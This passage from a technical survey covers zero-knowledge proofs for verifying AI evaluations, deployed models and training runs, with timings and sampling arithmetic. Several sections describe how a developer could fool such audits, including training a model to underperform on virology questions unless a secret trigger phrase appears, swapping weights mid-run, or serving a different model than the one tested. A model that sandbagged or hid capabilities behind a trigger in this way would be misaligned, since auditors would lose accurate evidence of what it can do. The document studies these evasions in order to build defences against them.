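At 8,192 tokens, making training repeatable adds 8.2% to the running time, which is most of the 10% that Cankaya allows for all verification. Matrix multiplication accounts for only about 0.8% and communication for almost nothing. Most of the extra time comes from the backward pass of attention, which computes how to change the attention weights. Its repeatable kernels are 23–82% slower than the ordinary ones, and the gap widens with sequence length, so the overhead could exceed 8.2% on longer texts. A newer scheduling method, DASH, runs 1.28 times as fast as the standard repeatable mode.

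Large models usually also need tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix product across several GPUs. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method for adding these results within a server was not repeatable for messages above 128 MB. The two repeatable settings reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

The paper does not measure how much this would slow a whole training run, and its two estimates differ. One is that the 64% loss could add 6–10% to the time of each step. The other is that the effect would probably be small, because the GPUs can compute while they communicate. The paper proposes a custom kernel with a fixed order of additions and suggests that it could match the normal speed, but the kernel is still only a design.

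Two AI laboratories already use repeatable software for production training. DeepSeek describes the performance loss as minimal, and Thinking Machines puts it at 5%. Both estimates come from the companies themselves, and the loss could be higher for a company with different software.

Fixing the software does not prevent hardware faults. Chips sometimes flip a bit without reporting an error, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours according to the studies that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. At that rate, a training run of ten million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' list of open problems includes a statistical test for distinguishing these faults from fraud.

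## Proving an evaluation run

An evaluation is much easier to prove than a training run. The weights stay fixed while the model answers questions, and the developer can run an integer copy of the model from the start, so the proof does not have to reproduce a GPU's rounding. In 2024, the fastest prover took up to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. By November 2026, two provers took less than two minutes for larger models.

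### The procedure

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, present what they call the first end-to-end demonstration of a proved evaluation. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and proves each answer against it. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor also withholds the test items until the developer has committed. Combining the two gives six steps:

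1. Commit: the developer publishes a Merkle root of the weights. The auditor accepts only one root per evaluation.
2. Fix the program: both sides agree on the prompt template, the maximum answer length, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. The auditor publishes a commitment to the test items.
3. Reveal: the auditor sends the items and a fresh random number, which determines any random choices the model makes.
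4. Run: the developer runs the model on every item and sends the answers, or a commitment to them.
5. Prove: the developer proves that each answer follows from the committed weights, and that the scoring rule gives the declared score.
6. Check: the auditor verifies the proofs and confirms that they refer to the agreed root, program and items, with each item counted once.

*zkLLMPoT* puts the second step first, which makes no difference as long as both come before the third.

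In the last step, the auditor must check more than whether the proofs it received are valid. Otherwise, the developer could leave out unfavorable items, or put a hidden instruction before each question and prove the model's answer to the combined text. Solberg therefore has the verifier convert the full text, including any system prompt, into tokens itself.

The developer can run the whole test at normal speed, save the inputs and outputs, and generate the proofs later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

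The simplest option is to give the auditor a bundle of all the individual proofs. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the bundle for the whole test set was under 100 MB. The auditor can use it to calculate the score and look for patterns that the score doesn't show, such as a face-recognition model being more accurate on white and male faces. But the bundle reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. South and colleagues also describe a circuit that checks all the proofs and releases only the score. With this circuit, the auditor has to inspect the scoring code beforehand because they cannot recalculate the score.

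### Why the weights come first

Suppose a developer wants a low score on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about bioweapons. If it sees the questions before it commits to the model's weights, it can fine-tune a copy of the model to get most of them wrong and commit to that copy. Every proof will pass, because the copy does give those answers. A developer that wants a high score on a coding test can similarly train on the solutions. Requiring the developer to commit to the weights before it sees the test rules out both.

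The program also has to be fixed before the developer sees the questions, because a developer that knew them could write the answers into a prompt template. The developer is limited to one root because, with 20 committed versions, it could wait for the questions and then name the version that gets the score it wants.

The developer sees the questions during the test and can train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new questions for each evaluation. Keeping the questions secret from the developer would require hardware that hides the model's input, such as a secure enclave.

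### Provers from 2024 to 2026

South and colleagues used ezkl, which converts a model in a standard file format into a circuit. It worked on many kinds of model, but only small ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the largest at 250,000 parameters. ZKML, a similar compiler from 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. zkLLM, also from 2024, used sum-check on a GPU, with special protocols for attention and nonlinear functions, and proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes.

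*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to catch providers that save money by secretly serving a smaller model. According to Solberg, zkGPT proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU, compared with 64 seconds on a single thread in the Spain tests.

Solberg's Sable and FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November, are two of the fastest provers of 2026, and both handle much larger models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The table also draws on *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) for zkLLM and on *Maverick* (2026) for FlashProve's time on a single request.

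| Prover and model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | – | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 32 | One CPU thread | 64 s | – | – |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s on one CPU core |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, one request | 1,024 | One H100 | 58.8 s | 19 MB | 21 s on one CPU thread |
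| FlashProve, the same model, batches of 24 | 1,024 | One H100 | About 9 s per request | 19 MB | 21 s on one CPU thread |

VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its batch rate of about 110 tokens per second.

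Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to compute the same tokens. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

Solberg and Anthropic each measured their own system, but there is an outside measurement of DeepProve, another recent prover. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* timed it at 57.1 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters on 24 CPU threads, which is 89% of the rate its developers reported.

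An auditor's choice between Sable and FlashProve depends mainly on whether the weights are public. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and each proof reveals a few encoded pieces of the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights, so an auditor could recover a secret model after about 19 tests of 1,000 items. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that how long a proof takes to generate might leak information about the weights. FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens, while Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384.

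To guard against faulty software, FlashProve's developers also proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in the same language. The slow verifier agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

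### What zkLLMPoT proves and what it timed

*zkLLMPoT* proves how well a committed model predicts texts the auditor chose. The usual measure is the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens in the text. A lower loss means better predictions. If a correct answer has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08.

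The auditor first chooses the loss function and a range of acceptable values. The trainer builds the circuit and commits to the weights before receiving the texts. It then computes the loss, commits to the output of every layer and proves the layers from last to first, as in GKR. If the proofs pass and the loss is in the acceptable range, the auditor accepts. The estimated security is about 127 bits.

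The auditor can test other properties by changing the texts or the final formula:

- A difference in loss between two groups of texts can reveal unequal treatment.
- An unusually low loss on one private document suggests that the model memorised it.
- The loss on a set of refusals measures how likely the model is to refuse.

Earlier studies of fine-tuning suggest that such differences can be large enough to detect. In one case, further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on that kind of text from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised it on the original kind from 1.19 to 1.63.

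The published times are for 512 tokens on one A100 GPU:

| Model | Committing to the weights, once | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

Proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model of that size, but this only has to be done once.

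These times are totals for selected operations, not measurements of a complete proof. The researchers timed each type of operation separately, on made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, then multiplied each time by how often the model uses that operation and added the results. In the study of larger models, they timed every size of matrix product but estimated the times for nonlinear operations from tests at other sizes. The GPU was running nothing else, and the same test ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared it.

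Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for the four models in the table. Its work grows quadratically with the number of tokens, so it would be 64 times as large at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

The loss also differs from an ordinary test score because the model is given the correct answer instead of generating its own. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the auditor can compare the losses of the four options, but not for essays or computer programs, which the model has to generate.

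### One pass can cover a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. South and colleagues assumed in 2024 that every generated token needs its own proof, so a 200-token answer would need 200 proofs, although the developer could produce them in parallel.

One proof is enough if the model's arithmetic is exact. When a model reads a text, it computes scores for the next token at every position, and these scores depend only on the tokens up to that position. Take a prompt of three tokens and an answer of two. The prover runs the model once over the first four tokens. The scores at position 3 determine the first answer token, and the scores at position 4 determine the second. Nothing reads the fifth token, so it doesn't need a position of its own. For a prompt of *P* tokens and an answer of *G* tokens, Solberg's proof covers

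- P + G − 1 positions

and shows that the last *G* of them lead to the declared answer. With rounding that varies from run to run, the scores from this single pass could differ from those the model saw while writing. Solberg avoids this by defining the model entirely in integers.

Many models sample randomly from the likely tokens, and the proof has to cover that step too. Suppose the scores give tokens A, B and C the weights 5, 3 and 2. A then gets the numbers 0 to 4, B gets 5 to 7, and C gets 8 and 9. If the auditor's random number yields 6, the only valid choice is B. If the developer could pick the random number, it could keep trying until the model gave a convenient answer. The developer could achieve the same effect by refusing to answer until a favourable number comes up, so the auditor should count refusals.

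The proof also has to show that the answer ended where the model would have ended it. Otherwise the developer could cut off the answer just before the dangerous part and still pass the check. Sable checks both the random choices and the ending, while FlashProve, according to Solberg, checks neither.

FlashProve's main benchmark proves only one token per request. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token of the reply did not measurably change its speed. This makes sense because a proof of the last token already has to cover all the text before it. However, Solberg notes that this check uses a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

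If one pass already covers every token in an answer, checking only a random token saves little work and gives much weaker evidence. In a 200-token answer, a developer might need to change only one token, so that it says B instead of C, and a random check would have a 1 in 200 chance of catching the change. Sampling whole test items is more useful than sampling tokens within an answer.

### The cost of a 1,000-item benchmark

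At 15 minutes per pass, 1,000 items take 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours on one GPU. If each token of a 200-token answer needed a separate proof of that length, the total would be 50,000 hours, or almost six years. With the newest figures and one proof per item, it looks like this:

| Prover | Tokens per item | Proving on one GPU | Checking on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rate, 13 billion parameters | One pass | 250 hours | – |
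| zkLLMPoT, 13 billion parameters, selected operations only | 512 | 36 hours | Under 9 minutes |
| Sable, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 26 hours | 5.3 hours |
| FlashProve, 400 billion parameters, in batches | 1,024 | 2.6 hours | 5.8 hours |

FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents per 4,096-token item at public GPU prices, so the whole test would cost $64. The developer can split the items across many GPUs, and the auditor can split the checking across many cores. Storage is a smaller problem, since Sable's proofs take up about 141 GB and FlashProve's about 19 GB.

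Proving takes longer for longer answers and larger models. Sable takes 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, or 111 hours for 1,000 items of that length. If Sable's time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the 4,096-token test would take about two weeks for Llama 3.1 405B on one GPU, or a little over three hours on 100 GPUs. Nobody has measured the proving time for a dense model of that size.

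The auditor can reduce the total proving time by having the developer prove only some items. Suppose the model really scores 20% and the developer wants to declare 12%, which would require falsifying 80 of the 1,000 answers. If the auditor picks 50 items at random after receiving all the answers, the chance of missing every false one is about 1.4%. With Sable, proving 50 items takes 77 minutes, compared with 26 hours for all 1,000. But even if all 50 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer falsified fewer than about 58 answers, so the declared score could still be wrong by almost six percentage points.

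### Tools, web pages and graders

In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and each tool's output becomes part of the model's next input. A proof of inference shows that the model's actions follow from the recorded inputs, but not that the tool outputs are genuine. A developer that wanted a low score could make the code tool return an error every time, and every proof would still pass.

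The auditor can prevent this by running the tools itself, or by having someone it trusts run them and sign the outputs. Because the proofs can come later, this does not have to slow the test. For web pages, the parties can use an oracle, a service that certifies which site supplied the data. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle cannot establish that the data are correct. If the developer controls the site, the certificate is of little use. Agents also produce long records, which would often exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens.

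The scoring also needs to be proved. This is easy for a fixed rule, such as comparing an answer with the letter B. If a human expert marks the answers, a signature can show who gave each mark but not that the mark was fair. If another language model marks them, the developer can commit to that model and prove its output too, but this requires a second proof for every item. It would rule out a change of grader, though the grader could still make mistakes or accept a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor that sees the answers can avoid the extra proof by running the grader itself.

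### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could pass the evaluation with one model and serve customers another, so South and colleagues check the same commitment again after deployment. A customer or auditor picks an answer it has received and challenges the developer to prove that the answer came from weights matching the commitment, which the developer cannot do if it used other weights.

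Random challenges can expose a provider that only occasionally substitutes a different model. If it does so for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges have about a 95% chance of catching it. At FlashProve's batch rate, the proofs would take about 47 minutes on one H100. The challenges should cover ordinary customers' requests, because a provider that recognised the auditor's account could serve the tested model only to that account.

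The two sides also need a record of what the provider originally sent. In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024), the client gets each prediction with a receipt that refers to the exact model used. In a later audit, the provider has to supply the model that matches the receipt, so it cannot substitute one that looks better.

For exact checks, the provider has to serve the integer copy. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Even an honest provider would therefore fail challenges if it served the floating-point model. The integer copy's answers can be slightly worse. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg's version stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K,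 a set of school mathematics problems.

The deployment check should cover the system prompt and tools as well as the weights. It does not cover models that the developer uses only internally, because no outsider receives an answer to challenge. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and the software's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research project.

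### Whether the test measures the capability

A proved score of 12% on a bioweapons test establishes how the committed model answered those questions under the agreed program. A poor prompt or a short limit on answer length can lower the score, so the model may be capable of much more. *zkLLMPoT* warns against reading its certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or fitness for a particular use.

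A dishonest developer could also train the model to answer all virology questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Committing to the weights first would not prevent this, because the developer needs to know only the topic, not the questions. The auditor can try several prompts but is unlikely to guess the phrase. Further training on virology might bring out the hidden knowledge, but if the weights are secret, the developer would have to do that training itself and prove that it did so honestly.

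## Proving every step of a training run

A proved evaluation establishes how a committed model answers questions, but not how the developer produced the model. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers that second claim. The prover publishes one commitment to a dataset D and another to a model W, and proves that it knows a dataset and a model that match the two commitments and satisfy

- W = Train(D)

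where Train is the declared algorithm with all its settings. The verifier learns nothing else about D or W. In 2023, Garg and another group of colleagues applied the idea to logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. Later systems cover neural networks and decision trees.

### What one step adds to inference

A model whose only weight is 3 predicts 3 × 2 = 6 for the input 2. An inference proof would cover only this multiplication. If the correct answer is 5, the trainer then computes the error, 6 − 5 = 1, and multiplies it by the input to get the gradient, 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8. A training proof has to cover these operations too, and show that the pair (2, 5) came from the committed dataset and that the weight 3 was the result of the previous step.

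For a real network, each step adds the following to the proof:

- Backward pass: a layer computes Y = XW from its inputs X and weights W. Going backward, the trainer starts from G, the gradient for Y, and computes XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer before. The prover therefore has three matrix products to prove per layer instead of one. ReLU lets a gradient through only where its input was positive, so the prover also has to keep the signs from the forward pass.
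- Optimizer update: plain gradient descent takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight. AdamW, a variant of Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight and needs a square root and a division.
- Batch selection: the prover shows that each example has a valid path to the dataset's Merkle root and that the declared rule selected it.
- Random seed: the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A trainer that can choose it could train with a thousand seeds and prove only the run with the result it wanted. The auditor should therefore contribute to the seed after the trainer has committed to the data.
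- Link to the previous step: the weights and optimizer averages at the start of a step must match the commitment from the end of the last one.

Committing to the changing weights takes a lot of computation in itself. In an evaluation, one commitment can serve millions of requests, but a training step changes every weight, so the prover needs a new commitment at every step. At the speed measured for zkLLMPoT, each commitment to the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours on one GPU. Including AdamW's two averages would roughly triple the amount of data.

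### Kaizen

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, present Kaizen, which proves training by mini-batch gradient descent. After each step, the prover holds a commitment to the current weights and a short proof that all the steps so far were correct. To extend the proof by one step, it

1. runs the step and commits to the new weights,
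2. proves the forward pass, backward pass and update with a GKR-style protocol built for gradient descent,
3. uses recursion to prove that both the old proof and the new one are valid and that the first ends with the weights from which the second starts.

The new proof replaces the old one and is no larger, so the trainer can stop after any number of steps without fixing the number in advance.

Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that can be aggregated, so the recursive circuit has less to check. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that their prover is 24 times faster than one using generic recursive proofs and has 1/27 of the memory overhead.

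They tested it on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per step. Each step took 15 minutes to prove, whereas a method 24 times slower would have taken six hours. The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The auditor's part of the problem is therefore more or less solved, at least for a network of this kind, but proving is still too slow for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as this version of VGG-11.

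Another system, zkDL, focuses on proving a single training step. It has a dedicated protocol for ReLU and arranges the circuit so the prover can work on all the layers in parallel, which reduces both proving time and proof size by a factor of the network's depth. For a 16-layer network, it proves a step in less than a minute with a proof of under 20 kB. But a million separate proofs of that size would total up to 20 GB, a problem Kaizen's recursion avoids.

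### Fine-tuning with most of the weights frozen

The systems that reach billions of parameters prove a restricted kind of training called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The prover commits to the frozen weights once and needs a new commitment only for the adapter. It can also skip the gradient for the frozen weights, which is one of the three large matrix products.

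VeriLoRA proves such steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, about a thousand times as long as running the step. Committing to the model takes another 156 to 554 seconds. Memory is nearly as much of a constraint as time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB in total over one step, which fits on the GPU only because the prover handles the layers one after another.

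*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also covers the training data and the sequence of steps. Its sampler has a public mode, in which anyone can recompute which examples went into each batch, and a private mode, which hides their positions in the dataset. The circuits cover the AdamW optimizer, and recursion combines the step proofs into one proof for each pass over the data, then combines those into one for the whole run. Proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4–6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to verify.

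These times appear to be about an eighth of VeriLoRA's, but they come from two to four GPUs, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists the model's size as not reported. Without it, nobody can tell which system is faster. The circuits also use fixed-point numbers and approximate softmax, which raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. That seems a small loss for a fine-tuned model, but a fine-tuning test can't show whether a long training run from scratch would tolerate the same approximations.

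### Checking finished decision trees

For some algorithms, the prover can show that training was correct without going through it again. XGBoost is a popular program for tabular data, such as loan records. It builds many small decision trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, start from the finished trees and check them as follows:

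1. Run every record through every tree, noting which leaf it reaches and what the prediction is after each tree.
2. For each tree, add up the errors of the records in each leaf, and combine these totals from the leaves up to the root.
3. Check that every split was the best one available and that every leaf has the right value.

Suppose there are four borrowers, aged 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the first two defaulted. If the starting prediction is 0.5 for everyone, the errors *g* (prediction minus outcome) are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Each record also has a curvature *h* of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. XGBoost scores a group of records by

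- (sum of g)² / (sum of h + λ)

where λ is a constant that discourages extreme values, and it chooses the split whose two groups have the highest total score. With λ = 0.5, splitting between 30 and 40 scores 1 + 1 = 2, while either of the other splits scores about 0.53. A prover that presented a tree split at age 25 would fail the third check.

After the first operation, the prover can check all the trees in parallel, although XGBoost had to build them in order. Melissaris and colleagues prove that the check accepts exactly the models that the training algorithm would have produced. The method works because XGBoost chooses splits by a fixed rule and never changes a tree afterwards, so the finished model records every step of its training. A neural network's weights are overwritten at every step, so a prover has to supply a record of those steps separately.

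XGBoost normally uses floating-point numbers, so Melissaris and colleagues wrote a fixed-point version. Its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original on three datasets. They found that a prover could cheat in earlier systems by making intermediate values overflow the modulus, and added range checks to prevent this. On random forests, a simpler way of combining decision trees, their prover was still 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, an earlier system. The prover and verifier run the protocol together, so the proof convinces only a verifier that takes part.

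### How long a full proof would take

A large training run may have around a million steps. At VeriLoRA's speed for 13 billion parameters, about 250 seconds per step, proving them would take

- 250 s × 10⁶ = 2.5 × 10⁸ s, or about eight years

on one GPU. This is an amount of work, not necessarily a waiting time. Once the trainer has the weights from before and after each step, separate machines can prove separate steps, so a thousand GPUs would need about three days, plus the time to join the proofs.

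The estimate is far too low for a frontier model. Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters. If its 15.6 trillion training tokens were spread over a million steps, each step would contain 15.6 million tokens. The fine-tuning tests in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* went up to 2,048. Training from scratch also changes all the weights, so it loses the savings from freezing them.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a step-by-step proof of training would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years, even for a small network, VGG-11, trained for 150 passes through the data. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, that is about 475,000 steps.

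Estimates are easier to compare as an overhead, here the GPU time for proving divided by the GPU time for the bare computation. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for inference at about 500,000, which they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They take the 803 seconds that zkLLM needed for one proof with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, count that proof as one token, and compare it with ordinary software that generates 668 tokens per second on the same kind of GPU.

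*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* treats the same 803 seconds as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. This lowers the overhead to a factor of about 260. But the comparison understates the overhead, because a GPU processes a text in one pass much faster than it generates one token by token. A pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.17 seconds at an A100's peak speed.

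| What the estimate compares | Proving | Bare computation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: one proof per generated token | 803 s per token | 668 tokens per second | About 540,000 |
| One proof per 2,048 tokens, against generation | 0.39 s per token | 668 tokens per second | About 260 |
| One proof per 2,048 tokens, against a single pass at peak speed | 803 s per pass | 0.17 s per pass | About 4,700 |
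| VeriLoRA: one fine-tuning step | 122–249 s per step | About a thousandth of that | About 1,000 |

Baker and colleagues' assumption fits a prover that needs a new proof for every token the model generates. In training, the model already has the whole text and processes it in one pass. The last two rows are therefore the better guide, and they suggest the overhead is probably in the thousands. GPUs rarely reach their peak speed, so the actual figure would be somewhat lower than 4,700.

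An overhead of 1,000 is still impractical. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken its 16,384 chips at least 27 days, so the proof would take them at least 74 years. Inference provers have become much faster since zkLLM, and training provers may too. But even at the overhead of about 72 reported for FlashProve, which proves only inference, the proof would take the same chips more than five years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only a random sample of the work.

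Even a much faster prover of this kind would not work for an ordinary floating-point training run, because all these systems prove fixed-point or integer versions of the computation.

### Certifying the finished model

The alternative is to prove a property of the final weights and ignore how the trainer arrived at them. zkLLMPoT proves a model's loss on texts the auditor chose. Other certificates concern the training data.

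One such property is nearness to an optimum. Several of the researchers behind directional sharpness took this approach in 2025, and it suits logistic regression because the loss has a single lowest point. A simpler case shows the idea. Suppose the model is one number *w* that should be as close as possible to the readings 4 and 7, and the loss is the average of (w − 4)² and (w − 7)². The gradient is 2w − 11. For a committed model w = 5.6, it is 0.2, and since the gradient changes by 2 for each unit of *w*, the model is within 0.2/2 = 0.1 of the best value. In general, if the loss curves upward at a rate of at least *m* in every direction,

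- distance to the optimum ≤ size of the gradient / m

The prover needs one pass over the data to prove the gradient, no matter how many steps the training took. The trainer also gains little from trying different seeds, because the bound keeps every acceptable model close to the same point.

Neural network losses don't have this shape. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has zero gradient at w = −1, 0 and 1, but w = 0 is a local maximum. A small gradient alone therefore doesn't show that a network is close to the best one.

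Directional sharpness is meant for neural networks. Sharpness is the most the loss can rise after a small change to the weights. If the loss is w², moving *w* from 0 to 0.1 raises it by 0.01, while with a loss of 100w² the same move raises it by 1. Models in flat regions, where sharpness is low, tend to do better on new data. Measuring sharpness once can be misleading, because a model may be in a small flat region surrounded by steep slopes, or the slopes for different examples may cancel out in the average. Tan, Gascón and colleagues therefore shift the weights repeatedly, using a small random batch of the training data each time, and record the sharpness after every shift. In their experiments, this exposed overfitted models and models with hidden backdoors that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had missed.

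The proof for VGG-11 took 88.87 minutes, about 80,000 times less than the estimated time for proving every step. However, the link between flatness and performance on new data is mostly empirical, and a developer that knows the test could look for a bad model that passes it. The certificate also assumes that the dataset is authentic, which would be hard to establish for a model trained on unsigned web pages.

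No certificate of this kind can show how much compute the trainer used, because very different amounts of work can produce the same weights. In the example with two readings, one trainer might reach 5.6 after a million steps and another might guess it. Both have a gradient of 0.2 and can produce the same proof. A developer that stole a finished model and its training data could certify it without training anything, so the proof gives no lower bound on the developer's compute. It gives no upper bound either, since a developer that used 10²⁶ operations could present the same certificate as if it had used 10²⁴. To enforce a compute threshold, the auditor needs evidence about the training steps.

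## Committing to a whole training run and proving a sample

An auditor can get evidence about a training run without a proof of every step. The trainer commits to each step during training, before it knows which steps it will have to prove, and cannot change the record afterward. The auditor then picks some steps at random, and the trainer proves only those.

The proving work is proportional to the number of steps sampled. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives an overhead of about 1,000 times for a fine-tuning step. At that overhead, proving 300 steps of a million-step run would take 300 × 1,000 / 10⁶, or 30%, of the compute used for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the work much further by also sampling within each step.

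### What a random sample can detect

Suppose a fraction *p* of the steps is false, meaning that the committed weights after the step do not follow from those before it. A random check lands on a true step with probability 1 − p, and *k* independent checks all do so with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The auditor therefore finds at least one false step with probability

- 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps in a run of a million | Chance that 300 checks find one |
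|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 3% |
| 1 | 0.03% |

If a fraction p of the steps are false, the auditor needs to check roughly 3/p steps for a 95% chance of detecting at least one. This rule fails when only one step is false. In a run of a million steps, the auditor would then have to check 950,000 of them, which is almost a full proof.

If all 300 checks pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the steps are false. If the trainer declared 10²⁵ operations in steps of equal size, the auditor can be equally confident that it did at least 9.9 × 10²⁴ of them as declared. The sample also supports claims about the general procedure, such as the architecture and the optimizer, because a different procedure would change most of the steps. For the same reason, the auditor would catch a trainer that exceeded a compute cap by secretly training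 a larger model throughout the run.

Sampling cannot rule out a small change. A false step can end with any weights, so the trainer could pause the run, train a copy of the model on a few forbidden documents, and continue from the copy as if it were the result of the next step. Every other step would be correct, and 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding the swap. The trainer could also swap in weights from a secret run that used ten times the declared compute, so sampling cannot reliably enforce a compute cap either. The auditor could make a swap harder by checking a few random weights at every step, since the optimizer changes each weight only slightly at a time. The trainer would then have to spread the swap over many false steps.

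Proving sampled steps doesn't reveal forbidden documents in the committed dataset, because a step that uses them can still be computed exactly as declared. The auditor can look for them by sampling the dataset itself. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 random documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 0.3% of the whole dataset. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain almost three million that the classifier would flag.

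A modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a trainer with a lot to lose. Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptographic work on covert adversaries, cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but it has to be over 3,300 times the gain if the chance is 0.03%.

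### Before and during training

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers the pre-training of dense models. It is a blueprint that nobody has built.

The commitment starts with a private training specification, which lists every operation in a training step with the sizes of its arrays, the number formats, the order of additions, the messages between chips and the rule for choosing each batch. The trainer publishes a hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights.

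On its own, this hash is only a declaration of intent. To tie it to actual training, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs the first training step on them. The trainer then makes a "genesis proof" that it used the chosen examples and that the step followed the specification. The trainer could not have prepared this step in advance, because the auditor chose the examples after the commitment.

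A compute cap also requires proof that the starting weights were untrained, which the genesis proof does not provide. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that proof to a later upgrade, which still needs exact rules for generating the starting weights.

During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays per layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to attention, and the output of attention. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens in Llama 3.1 405B, this means hashing about 35 GB. The trainer links the records of successive steps in a chain:

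- link(t) = H(link(t − 1), commitments from step t, record of network traffic in step t, t)

Changing an early step would change every later link. At the end of the run, the auditor signs the last link, which fixes the whole chain.

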